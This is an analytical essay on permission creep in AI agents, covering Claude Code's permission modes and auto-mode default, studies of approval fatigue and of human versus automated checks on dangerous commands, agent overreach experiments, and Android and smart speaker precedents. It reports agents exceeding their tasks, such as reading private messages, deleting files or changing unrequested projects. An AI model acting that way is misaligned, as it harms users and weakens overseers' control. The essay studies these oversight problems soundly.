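The most detailed figures concern Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands on the programmer's computer. These commands can do anything from listing the files in a folder to deleting them all. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of AI agents, Claude Code could read files by default but needed explicit approval to edit them or run commands.

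Users can reduce the number of prompts by telling the agent not to ask again about a kind of command, writing a standing rule in their settings, or switching to another mode. The table shows four of the modes in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

| Mode | What runs without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the project folder, and some other actions that need no approval |
| Accept edits | File edits and common file commands, such as copying and moving, as well as reading |
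| Auto | Almost everything, subject to an automated check by a second AI model |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no such check |

Anthropic recommends the bypass mode only for isolated environments, where a mistake can do less damage.

### What changes with experience

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people used Claude Code. New users approved every action automatically in about 20% of their sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among people with about 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does in response to one message.)

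Anthropic sees this as a change in how users oversee agents. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That explanation is plausible, but an interruption can come too late to prevent a deletion.

Growing trust may not explain all of the increase in automatic approval. Anthropic noted, in a passage reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that Claude Code asked about each action by default, so some users may just have been adjusting it to their preferences. People who disliked handing over control may also have quit long before their 750th session, which would raise the average rate of automatic approval among those who stayed.

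*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent figures from almost 18,000 sessions that programmers had agreed to log publicly. Users of Claude Code interrupted it in only 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but they pushed back on its work after about 46% of prompts, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. So they were checking the work, mostly after the agent had finished. Checking afterwards is a good way to find a mistake in a program, but it cannot undo publishing a password. People who volunteer to log their sessions may be more attentive than most users.

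### Approving prompts and rejecting plans

By mid-2026, users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But when the agent presented a plan for the whole task, they rejected it 39% of the time.

Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so someone who read every one attentively might also approve 97% of them. The approval rate therefore does not prove that people were careless. The 39% figure for plans suggests that people engage more when they have a proposal to consider. But programmers can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this figure does not measure how well they spot danger.

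Users' settings show more directly how far they had stopped deciding case by case. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command at all and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly as much. If these are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule let the agent run nearly anything, but if they are shares of the people with rules, about a quarter of all users did. Users also started 25% of interactive sessions in bypass mode.

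Users wrote these rules deliberately, so the rules count as decisions. But one rule can replace hundreds of later decisions. A programmer who allows Python so that an agent can run a test, for example, may not consider what else a Python program can do.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handled permission prompts. They interviewed 18 people and then ran a survey, in which 107 people answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

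Most survey respondents also said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 58.9% said they would never let an agent see their email or other personal information. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so software should not treat it as a lasting preference. They cite an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code. If Anthropic calculated that figure and the later 97% in the same way, refusals fell from 7% of prompts to 3%.

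Reading a permission prompt carefully does not always help, because prompts typically show the command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge. Some cases fall into both groups.

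### The new default

Anthropic introduced a test version of auto mode in March 2026, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, *Anthropic вмикає автоматичний режим Клода Кода за замовчуванням*, 2026). At first, users had to turn it on. Anthropic announced on 7 August that this would change, and from 14 August new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode (Hall, *PSA*, 2026).

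The effect of the change depended on each user's existing settings. Users who had never chosen a mode received a notice, and their new sessions started in auto mode. Those who had set a different default might see one prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. Anthropic did not change pinned defaults, such as those fixed by a team's administrator. Anyone could return to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut.

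On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Customers on the Enterprise plan, and people who used Claude Code through cloud services, at first had to opt in. According to the current documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and in VS Code, whatever the customer's plan.

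### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

To justify the new default, Anthropic compared the automated check with people. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a specially built environment, not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study concerned approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, but only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

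The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that the check allowed. The remaining numbers follow:

143 − 6 = 137 stopped by both

1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6 = 110 stopped by neither

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
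|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second safeguard. If a command had been stopped whenever the person refused it or the check blocked it, 943 commands (89.6%) would have been stopped, barely more than the check stopped alone. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. People might pay closer attention if they saw only a few doubtful commands, but this test did not measure that.

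People also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed the same. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not state whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, the people who had answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

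The test covered only dangerous commands, so it does not measure how often the testers or the check would have stopped a harmless one. The testers also had no files of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than someone working on a project that mattered to them, though the 97% approval rate in ordinary use suggests that real users rarely refuse either.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because people had to opt in to auto mode at the time, so those who did may have differed from other users in their skill or their tasks. The percentages also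 cover only flagged sessions and do not measure how common such harm was in all sessions.

### When people write the rules in advance

People who tire of answering prompts could instead decide once, in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who had no professional software background.

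Each participant supervised an imaginary assistant through a single day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and planning a trip. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the participant had set. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks. For instance, the assistant tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, read the user's private messages and permanently delete an old work timesheet.

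Yan divided the participants among three designs:

- **Approval of each action.** The participant allowed or refused all 18.
- **Automated review.** An AI model had approved eight actions in advance and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Standing rules.** The participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

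| Design | Average prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach prompts that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Automated review | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

Standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action, so about 1.4 more unrequested actions out of seven went through per person. Standing rules and automated review differed by 14.5 points, but the difference was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

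The rules failed mainly because participants used most of them to put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote, and when the assistant later asked, they usually agreed. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under standing rules, participants had approved 133 at the time, and only 15 had run automatically under an "allow" rule.

Choosing "ask" for spending is understandable, since "never" would also have stopped the assistant from booking the airport ride. The private information category contained only overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing legitimate there. But the participants set the rule without knowing which requests would come, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask" while only 10 chose "never".

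Before the simulated day began, Yan also asked participants about similar actions in general terms. In 56 cases, a participant said the assistant should never do something but then wrote an "ask" rule that covered it. Participants later approved the request in 24 of those cases. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds once they saw the details. Yan's data cannot show why they approved these requests, or why people with standing rules approved a larger share of prompts than the others.

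Yan recruited extra people for the standing rules group after the original random assignment, which weakens the design. The gap was similar without them, at 25 points. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how much overreach they had stopped.

### Sharing more than the task needs

Agents also need permission to use personal information. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied over-permissioning, or granting more access than a task needs. They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which details it could share with tools such as a travel booking service. In five of the 20 permission questions, the assistant also requested information that the task did not require. Every question included a warning that this could happen.

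Only 3% of participants never over-shared, and over-sharing was much more common than withholding something necessary. People were most cautious with obviously sensitive details, refusing to give a Social Security number in about 46% of the cases where the task needed one. But they granted unnecessary access to the name of an online workspace in 89% of cases, perhaps because they did not know whether the assistant needed it.

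Mistaken beliefs explain part of the over-sharing. Participants shared unnecessary information about 78% of the time when they wrongly thought it was necessary, and still did so about 38% of the time when they recognised it was not. Better explanations from the agent might therefore reduce over-sharing but would not end it.

Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict people's decisions, so that an assistant could answer some requests for them. It combined each person's earlier choices with those of people who had made similar ones. The model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% on the quarter of requests where it was most confident.

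In the data used to test the model, people had allowed 5,244 of 7,563 requests, so a program that approved every request would have been right 69% of the time. Without any record of a person's earlier choices, the model was slightly less accurate, at 66.9%. Given the person's decisions from one to four earlier tasks, its accuracy rose to 77.7%. The complete model would still have shared about 15% of the information that people wanted to withhold.

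A model that correctly predicts what a person would choose can still grant bad permissions. Someone who tends to over-share could end up with an assistant that also over-shares, and does so faster. Wu and colleagues reduced one risk by training their model only on answers of "always share" or "never share", which are closer to a considered preference than a hurried click on "allow".

### Why human approval failed in one test and did better in another

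People stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, and about 60% of the overreach in Yan's test when they had to approve each action. The experiments put people in very different positions, so the two results may not conflict.

| | Anthropic's test | Yan's group that approved each action |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,053 paid professional testers | 34 people without software backgrounds |
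| Main task | Coding, with prompts as interruptions | Supervising the assistant |
| Number of prompts | More than 50 in some sessions | 18 |
| Prompts they should have refused | One | Seven |
| What the prompt showed | A command | A plain description, with the data, recipient or amount |
| Share stopped | 13.6% | About 60% |

Fatigue can explain only part of the gap. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and 5% later, a fall that the number of prompts may explain. But Yan's participants stopped 60%, and something else must explain most of the difference between that and 17%.

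The participants' task is one likely cause. Yan told people that their job was to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant" and asked them to answer carefully. Anthropic's testers, much like programmers at work, had code to produce, and each prompt delayed it.

The danger was also easier to see in Yan's study. Anyone can understand "Read your private messages", but understanding a command may take technical knowledge and careful reading. Anthropic describes its commands as clearly dangerous, and they may have looked that way to someone who stopped to read them. Yan's participants did poorly when the problem was less obvious. Of the 34 people who approved actions one at a time, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

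More than a third of the permission prompts in Yan's study should have been refused, so participants were regularly reminded to stay alert. In Anthropic's test, people had learned from every earlier prompt that approving was safe. Participants in Yan's study who were asked to approve each action individually still allowed 94% of the necessary ones, so they were not just refusing more of everything.

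Neither experiment varied these conditions separately, so the results don't show which mattered most. Technical experience is the least likely explanation, because it should have helped Anthropic's testers. A useful next experiment would be to show programmers the same dangerous commands with a plain description of the effects, and see whether they stop more of the commands.

### Two readings of auto mode

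The new default can be seen as widening what the agent does without being asked. On 13 August, Claude Code stopped before running most commands for a customer who had never changed the settings. In a new session the next day, it ran them unless the automated check flagged them. Anthropic told these customers about the change but did not wait for them to agree, so for them the change fits the definition of permission creep. Vonk (2026) had chosen auto mode months earlier, but wrote in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that "a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

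The other reading is that auto mode is a better safeguard than approval by someone who isn't paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve requests as a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings indicate. By that standard, Claude Code was already acting almost freely when users approved 97% of its requests. In Anthropic's test, people let through 86% of the dangerous commands, compared with 11% for auto mode's check. Auto mode also narrows some permissions by ignoring standing rules that would allow any command.

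Both readings are right, because one concerns what users have agreed to and the other concerns what happens. The evidence favours auto mode for a busy programmer who approves prompts without reading them. The evidence is less clear for someone who reads them, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Approval prompts also let people refuse actions that are harmless but unwanted. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Anthropic's comparison measured dangerous commands and serious harm, so it does not show whether auto mode is better at preventing such overreach.

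Anthropic produced all the evidence that its check outperforms people, and it has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Independent research supports part of its case. Programmers told Salerno and colleagues that they had become less careful, but none of these studies repeated the comparison between people and the check. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found considerable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. Researchers have proposed many designs besides answering every prompt or trusting an automated check.

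There is less evidence to support the extension to most Claude apps in October, because Anthropic says the data in its article applies specifically to Claude Code. Many people who use the other apps are not programmers and may ask for help with email or travel, as Yan's participants did. Those participants saw few prompts, with plain descriptions, and the ones who approved each action stopped more than half of the overreach.

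## Why permissions widen, and whether the reasons apply to agents

Anthropic justified letting Claude Code do more without asking partly by saying that people were approving almost everything anyway. Smart speaker makers had other reasons for their changes, and a forecast for agents depends on which of those reasons apply to them. Five explanations fit the speaker record. Each rests on premises that may be true of speakers but not of agents, and each leads to a prediction that later evidence could contradict.

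### Companies want data from real use

Recordings of real requests reveal mistakes that an assistant's developers can't foresee. Gathering recordings by default brings in more of them, from a wider range of people, than asking users to opt in. That would give a company that wants a better product a reason to seek wider permission to keep and use data. Amazon defended human review in much this way. But Apple and Google managed with opt-in review, so a company that wants real recordings doesn't necessarily need everyone's.

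The argument also applies to agents, because their mistakes depend on what is in a particular mailbox or folder. Agents also need personal data to do their tasks, which makes it harder for users to tell how much of the access serves them and how much serves the developer. If companies widen permissions because they want training data, they will at first use a connected account only to help its owner, and later use it by default to train models. This explanation would lose support if, through several years of competition, the leading developers trained on connected accounts only when users opted in.

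### Defaults stay where companies put them

Most people leave settings alone, the company chooses the default, and the company gains from a default that grants wide permissions. Only the company's gain explains why permissions widen rather than narrow. People leave narrow defaults alone too. Google's default of not saving Assistant recordings, for example, has lasted since 2020. Defaults therefore explain how many people a change reaches and why it lasts, but not why the company made it.

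This argument fits memory well, because memory is on by default in most assistants and works without interrupting anyone. It applies poorly to approval prompts, which take up users' time every day. Nearly half of Claude Code's active users had changed their settings by writing a rule that removed some of these prompts, which widened the agent's permissions.

Memory settings will probably stay close to whatever default the company sets, while users will probably move towards fewer approval prompts even if the default is to ask. It would be evidence against the first prediction if a large share of users turned memory off, and against the second if users still approved each action by hand after a year.

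### Each step looks small beside the last

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will make a decision you oppose. The existence of a sensible line between the two decisions doesn't remove the risk, because other people will choose where to draw it, and for the owner of a smart speaker those people work at the company.

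One of his mechanisms is "small change apathy". People have limited time, so they ignore small changes, even if they would have resisted the whole series if someone had proposed it all at once. Koops' account of function creep describes a similar process.

Another mechanism requires no inattention at all. Suppose a city considers putting cameras on its street lamps and erasing the tapes every day. One fifth of voters oppose any cameras, one fifth want them only if the city erases the tapes, and three fifths would also like an archive and face recognition. In both groups that favour cameras, 30% object to the cost. The votes then come out as follows:

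- Cameras with daily erasure: 14% + 42% = 56%, so the plan passes.
- The full system, proposed at the start: 42%, so it fails.
- The full system, proposed once the cameras are up: 60%, so it passes.

The city has already spent the money, so cost is no longer an objection to the broader plan. Voters who wanted only the modest plan have therefore helped bring about the one they opposed, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

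A connected mailbox resembles those cameras. If a customer has linked one so that an assistant can track parcels, the company can later use it for the assistant's memory by changing its software, without the customer setting up anything else. ChatGPT's memory expanded similarly, from saved facts to all past conversations and then to connected apps.

Volokh describes a third mechanism in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, a post on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. A middle position can become untenable because it is burdensome to run. His example is a legal test that judges find hard to apply. Having the user approve every action is also a middle position, between giving an agent no access and letting it act freely, and the programmers who complained about constant clicking found it burdensome.

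Volokh's theory needs some adjustment to fit products because he wrote about voters, legislators and judges. A company doesn't need most of its customers to approve a change, which makes a slippery slope more likely, but each customer can leave without persuading anyone else. Volokh also acknowledges that people may sometimes object more to a series of small changes than to one large one, and he treats slippery slopes as a real risk rather than a certainty.

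If permissions widen because each step is small, agents' permissions will grow mainly through connections that users have already made. An agent's memory can grow that way, but its tool access often begins with one very large step. *AI Agents and Memory*, a brief from the US think tank New America, describes a choice between delegating sweeping authority to an agent and giving it none. If most people connect their email, files and calendar on the first day, gradual change can't explain why they agreed to it.

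### Leaving becomes expensive

Someone who has spent years setting up routines, linked lamps and voice profiles would lose that work by switching to another product. A company can therefore impose a change on its existing customers that might have put them off at the start. The evidence for this from speakers is thin, because none of the studies of owners measured how many stayed for this reason. Customers who refuse to let Amazon store recordings do lose their voice ID, though.

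Memory strengthens the argument, because a person who switches assistants would lose what the old one had learned about them. Tool access may weaken the argument. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a shared technical standard that New America compares to a USB-C plug. If rival agents use the same standard, a user can reconnect a calendar to another one fairly easily, but has no comparable way to move three years of accumulated preferences.

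This explanation predicts that companies will widen memory permissions more readily than tool access, and will apply the change to long-standing accounts, not only new ones. It would look weak if many long-standing users left after such a change, or if permissions widened just as fast once users could move their memories between assistants.

### Penalties arrive late and cost little

A company benefits immediately from wider permissions, while any penalty is uncertain and years away. Google's $68 million settlement over the Assistant won final approval more than seven years after the lawsuit began. A company that expects the next case to go the same way has little reason to limit the permissions it seeks.

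Whether this holds for agents depends on how easily users can notice the harm. A programmer whose agent deletes a folder may notice within minutes, complain in public and cancel a subscription. Someone whose email has gone into a training set may never find out, just as speaker owners did not know about human reviewers. If the argument is right, companies will quickly correct agents' power to delete, send and spend, but will be slower to limit what agents read and remember. A company that narrowed its use of stored data without a leak, a lawsuit or pressure from a regulator would be evidence against the argument. Amazon's move to an opt-in voice ID is a partial counterexample. If the pending Illinois voiceprint case prompted the move, the risk of a large enough penalty can lead a company to narrow its data use before it has to pay.

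### A second case: permissions on Android phones

Phone apps offer a test of these explanations because each version of an app lists the permissions it requests. Google's Android system classes some permissions as "dangerous" because they give access to private data or sensitive features, such as a phone's location or microphone. Before Android 6.0, released in late 2015, users had to accept the whole list to install an app.

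*Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (Wei, Gomez and colleagues, 2012) compared 1,703 versions of 237 popular apps over at least three years and counted 857 added permissions and 183 deleted ones. Changes to Android itself accounted for only 14 of the additions, so developers had chosen nearly all the rest. The researchers then used a program to identify overprivileged apps, meaning those that requested permissions they never used. They found that 19.6% of the apps became overprivileged as they developed, while 25.2% were overprivileged from the beginning and remained so. Another 11.6% started out overprivileged but later dropped the unused permissions.

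Those apps had all survived for years and released regular updates, so they may have grown more than most. Taylor and Martinovic (2016), in *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store*, avoided this problem by recording the dangerous permissions of about 1.6 million apps between October 2014 and June 2016. In an average quarter, 86% of apps had no update at all. Among those that did:

| Change in dangerous permissions | Share of updated apps |
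|---|---|
| Added at least one | 13.2% |
| Removed at least one | 7.9% |
| No change | 78.9% |

The average number of dangerous permissions in apps with more than a million downloads rose from 5.1 to 5.5 over the 20 months, and the average for less popular apps rose by less. Permissions on phones crept upwards, but slowly, and a substantial minority of the changes reduced them.

The details support some of the five explanations better than others. In a random sample, 4.8% of free apps added permissions, compared with 2.1% of paid ones. Free apps often depend on advertising, so the difference fits the explanation that developers want data, though they may have wanted it more for advertisers than for improving the product.

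Permissions also widened in small steps, which Android's design made easier. Once a user had accepted one permission, Android automatically granted others from the same group. An app with access to a phone's approximate location could add precise location in an update without a new decision from the user, which is permission creep in the same sense as with speakers.

The evidence that permissions widen because users find it hard to leave is ambiguous. In the sample, 18.3% of apps with more than a million downloads added permissions, compared with 4.6% of the others. Developers of the popular apps may have relied on users being reluctant to leave, or popular apps may just add more features.

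Developer mistakes appear to be a sixth cause of widening permissions on phones. Permission to write to the calendar was both the most frequently added and the most frequently removed. In 7,574 cases an app added it and later dropped it, which Taylor and Martinovic attribute to confusion about whether the apps needed it. An agent's developer can make the same mistake, and so can a user who writes a broad rule to allow one command.

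### What later controls achieved

Android 6.0 made apps ask for each dangerous permission while in use, so that people could refuse one and keep the app. Google gave developers about three years to adopt the new system. Until they did, their apps could still ask for every permission at installation, even on new phones. Mayya and Viswanathan (2019), in *Delaying Informed Consent*, followed 13,599 popular apps for two years. Developers whose apps asked for more than they needed tended to delay the switch, especially if the extra permissions were not essential. This is the clearest evidence that some developers knowingly protected their access to data. The delay also hurt their apps in the marketplace, which suggests that users or Google penalised it within months.

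Taylor and Martinovic cite an experiment in which 40.4% of users kept accepting intrusive and unnecessary permission requests even when asked at the moment of use.

Google had more success when it put pressure on developers. From August 2017, it warned them before they published an app if the app requested a permission that very few similar apps requested. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) describes how a program found 150 to 200 similar apps for each app by comparing the apps' descriptions and the suggestions that people clicked on in the store. Developers removed permissions from 59% of the apps that received a warning, which affected more than 55 billion installations. Some developers would have removed permissions anyway, but the researchers, who all worked for Google, found that the warnings significantly increased the number of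 removals.

The warning was optional, though it reminded developers that unnecessary requests could make an app less visible in Google's store. In October 2018 Google also announced restrictions on which apps could request access to call logs and text messages.

Automatic revocation removes permissions when users do nothing. Android 11 introduced a feature that withdraws an app's permissions if nobody has opened the app for a few months. According to *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices* (Visontay and Jiang, 2021), Google began extending it in December 2021 to phones running versions as old as Android 6.0. It is on by default only for apps built for Android 11 or later, and an app that works mainly in the background can ask the user to turn it off. Google published no figures on how many permissions the feature would withdraw. The feature's advantage is that users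 don't have to know about it. *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023) found end users who did not know how to remove a permission and others who feared that removing one would break the app. None of the participants mentioned Android's automatic checks.

Android 10 let people share their location with an app only while they were using it, and Android 11 added one-time permissions, which make an app ask again the next time. Both changes narrow what a single "yes" allows, but the studies described here did not measure how much either change reduced data collection.

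There is also no good evidence that requests fell overall. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Evolving Permission Usage in Android Apps* (Alkinoon, Dang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 5,000 apps from 2019 to 2023. Among those that no antivirus program had flagged, the share with permission to write to a phone's shared storage fell from about 76% to 47%, while the share with precise location rose from 90% to 97%. But the study compared different apps each year, and it searched each app's code for the names of permissions, which may pick up some that the app never requests. Such overcounting could explain why its figure for location is so much higher than the 25% that Taylor and Martinovic found in 2016.

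Google set the rules for Android, but the apps that wanted data usually belonged to other developers, so Google could discipline an app with little harm to itself. Amazon set the rules for its own assistant on the Echo, and most agent developers likewise set the rules for their own agents. Agent developers may restrain outside tools sooner than they restrain their own products.

### Objections to the comparison

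*One product family is a weak basis for prediction.* Smart speakers come from a handful of companies, and most of the record comes from three of them. Permissions also tended to grow on Android, a very different case with more than a million apps. But researchers studied both products because they already suspected a problem. Nobody has drawn a random sample of technologies and counted how often permissions widened. We can therefore use the two cases as evidence that the causes operate, but not to estimate a rate of growth for agents.

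*An agent needs access to do its job, so growth may be what users want.* This is a strong argument. New America gives the example of an agent that renews a driving licence and might need a person's calendar, medical records and bank statements. Somebody who wants that service wants the agent to have that access. But needing data for one task doesn't justify keeping access to it afterwards, and people often dislike what they have technically allowed. In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues recorded when apps used protected data on the phones of 36 people. At least 80% of the participants would have blocked at least one request, and overall they considered more than a third of the requests invasive.

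Developers also have a technical reason to grant too much access. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent can use only the tools and data it knows about, so developers often give it everything in case a task calls for it. The gap between what an agent can reach and what it uses is a better sign of permission creep than total access. If that gap stayed small while access grew, the objection would be right.

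*Agents can cause immediate damage, which may bring faster correction.* This is probably true of deleted files and unwanted purchases, but less true of an agent that only reads, since copying a medical record leaves the original in place. A fast correction also may not narrow the agent's permissions. For example, Anthropic's auto mode made Claude Code better guarded but also freer to act.

*Workplaces have administrators who can set limits.* An administrator can refuse a connection for a thousand people at once, which no household can do. But administrators are short of time. In July 2026 Microsoft described a common pattern in which a team gives an agent broad permission to read because the job seems harmless. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, it grants more access than it meant to instead of redesigning the role. In another pattern, an agent's access to email,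 files, support tickets and code looks acceptable for each service separately, but nobody has approved the combination. Microsoft sells software for managing such access, so it has an interest in the problem, but both patterns match the argument about small steps. Administrators can slow the growth if they review old permissions as well as approving new ones.

*Some speaker permissions narrowed.* Google stopped saving recordings by default, Apple made human review opt-in, and Amazon dropped automatic voice recognition, so permissions do not always widen. Most of these changes followed leaks or lawsuits, which had made the old permissions more damaging to keep. That is consistent with the argument about penalties, but the whole approach risks becoming impossible to refute if it explains every widening by the company's interests and every narrowing by outside pressure. To test it, researchers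 would have to state in advance which permissions they expect to widen, then count the cases where companies narrowed them without pressure.

### Remedies

Four proposals would change how agents receive and keep access. The table matches each with the cause it mainly addresses.

| Remedy | How it works | Main cause addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring permissions | Access ends on a set date unless the user renews it | Defaults persist |
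| Access limited to a task | The agent can reach only what one job requires, and loses access afterwards | Each step looks small |
| Fresh consent for new purposes | The company asks again before it uses existing data in a new way | Companies want data from real use |
| Separate identities for agents | The agent acts under its own account, not its user's | Penalties arrive late |

When permissions expire, inertia reduces access, because a person who does nothing ends up granting less. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice. Android withdraws permissions from apps that fall out of use, but this rule would need changing for agents, since one that checks a mailbox every night is always in use. The expiry period would have to run from the user's last relevant request or from a fixed date. Short expiry periods would bring back frequent prompts,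 which people approve without much thought.

Limiting access to a single task removes the leftover connection that makes it easy to widen permissions later. For workplaces, Microsoft recommends giving agents a minimal permanent role and adding access only while a particular job needs it. It also advises giving reading and writing to separate roles or tools, so that an agent looking for errors can't also delete the files that contain them. Consumer agents are harder to limit this way. Wu and colleagues note that granting permissions at installation requires a developer to know beforehand what the software will need, whereas an agent's needs often become clear only halfway through a task. Asking the user each time would defeat the purpose of automation. Their model for predicting people's decisions would reduce the number of prompts, but it would also leave some permission decisions to a machine.

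Fresh consent applies most directly to training and advertising, where the company can name the new purpose in a sentence. It works less well for an agent's everyday tasks. New America notes that one instruction can set off actions across dozens of services that the user never sees, and that agents combine data in ways nobody can fully specify in advance. A company could still separate "use my email to do what I ask" from every other use, and ask again only when it wants to use the email for something else.

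A firm promise of this kind could benefit the company too. Volokh points out that people may reject a useful first step because they fear the next one, and that a reliable barrier to the next step makes the first easier to accept. Someone who knows that an assistant can't train on their email may be more willing to connect it. But the barrier has to be hard to remove. Amazon's option to process requests on the Echo itself was a barrier until Amazon withdrew it.

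Giving an agent a separate identity doesn't by itself reduce its access, but it helps after something goes wrong. If an agent uses its owner's login, the records may show that someone deleted a file but not whether the person or the agent did it. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own account and a named human owner, and logging which role it used and on whose behalf it acted. Investigators could then find out sooner who was responsible, and the owner could shut the agent out without changing their own password. People who suspect an assistant of reading their mail could also use the log to support a complaint, if they had a right to see it.

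None of the four remedies makes it easier to leave an assistant. That would require letting users move its memory to a competitor in a form the competitor could use. The old company would then have more reason to keep users satisfied, but two companies would hold the information unless the old one deleted its copy.
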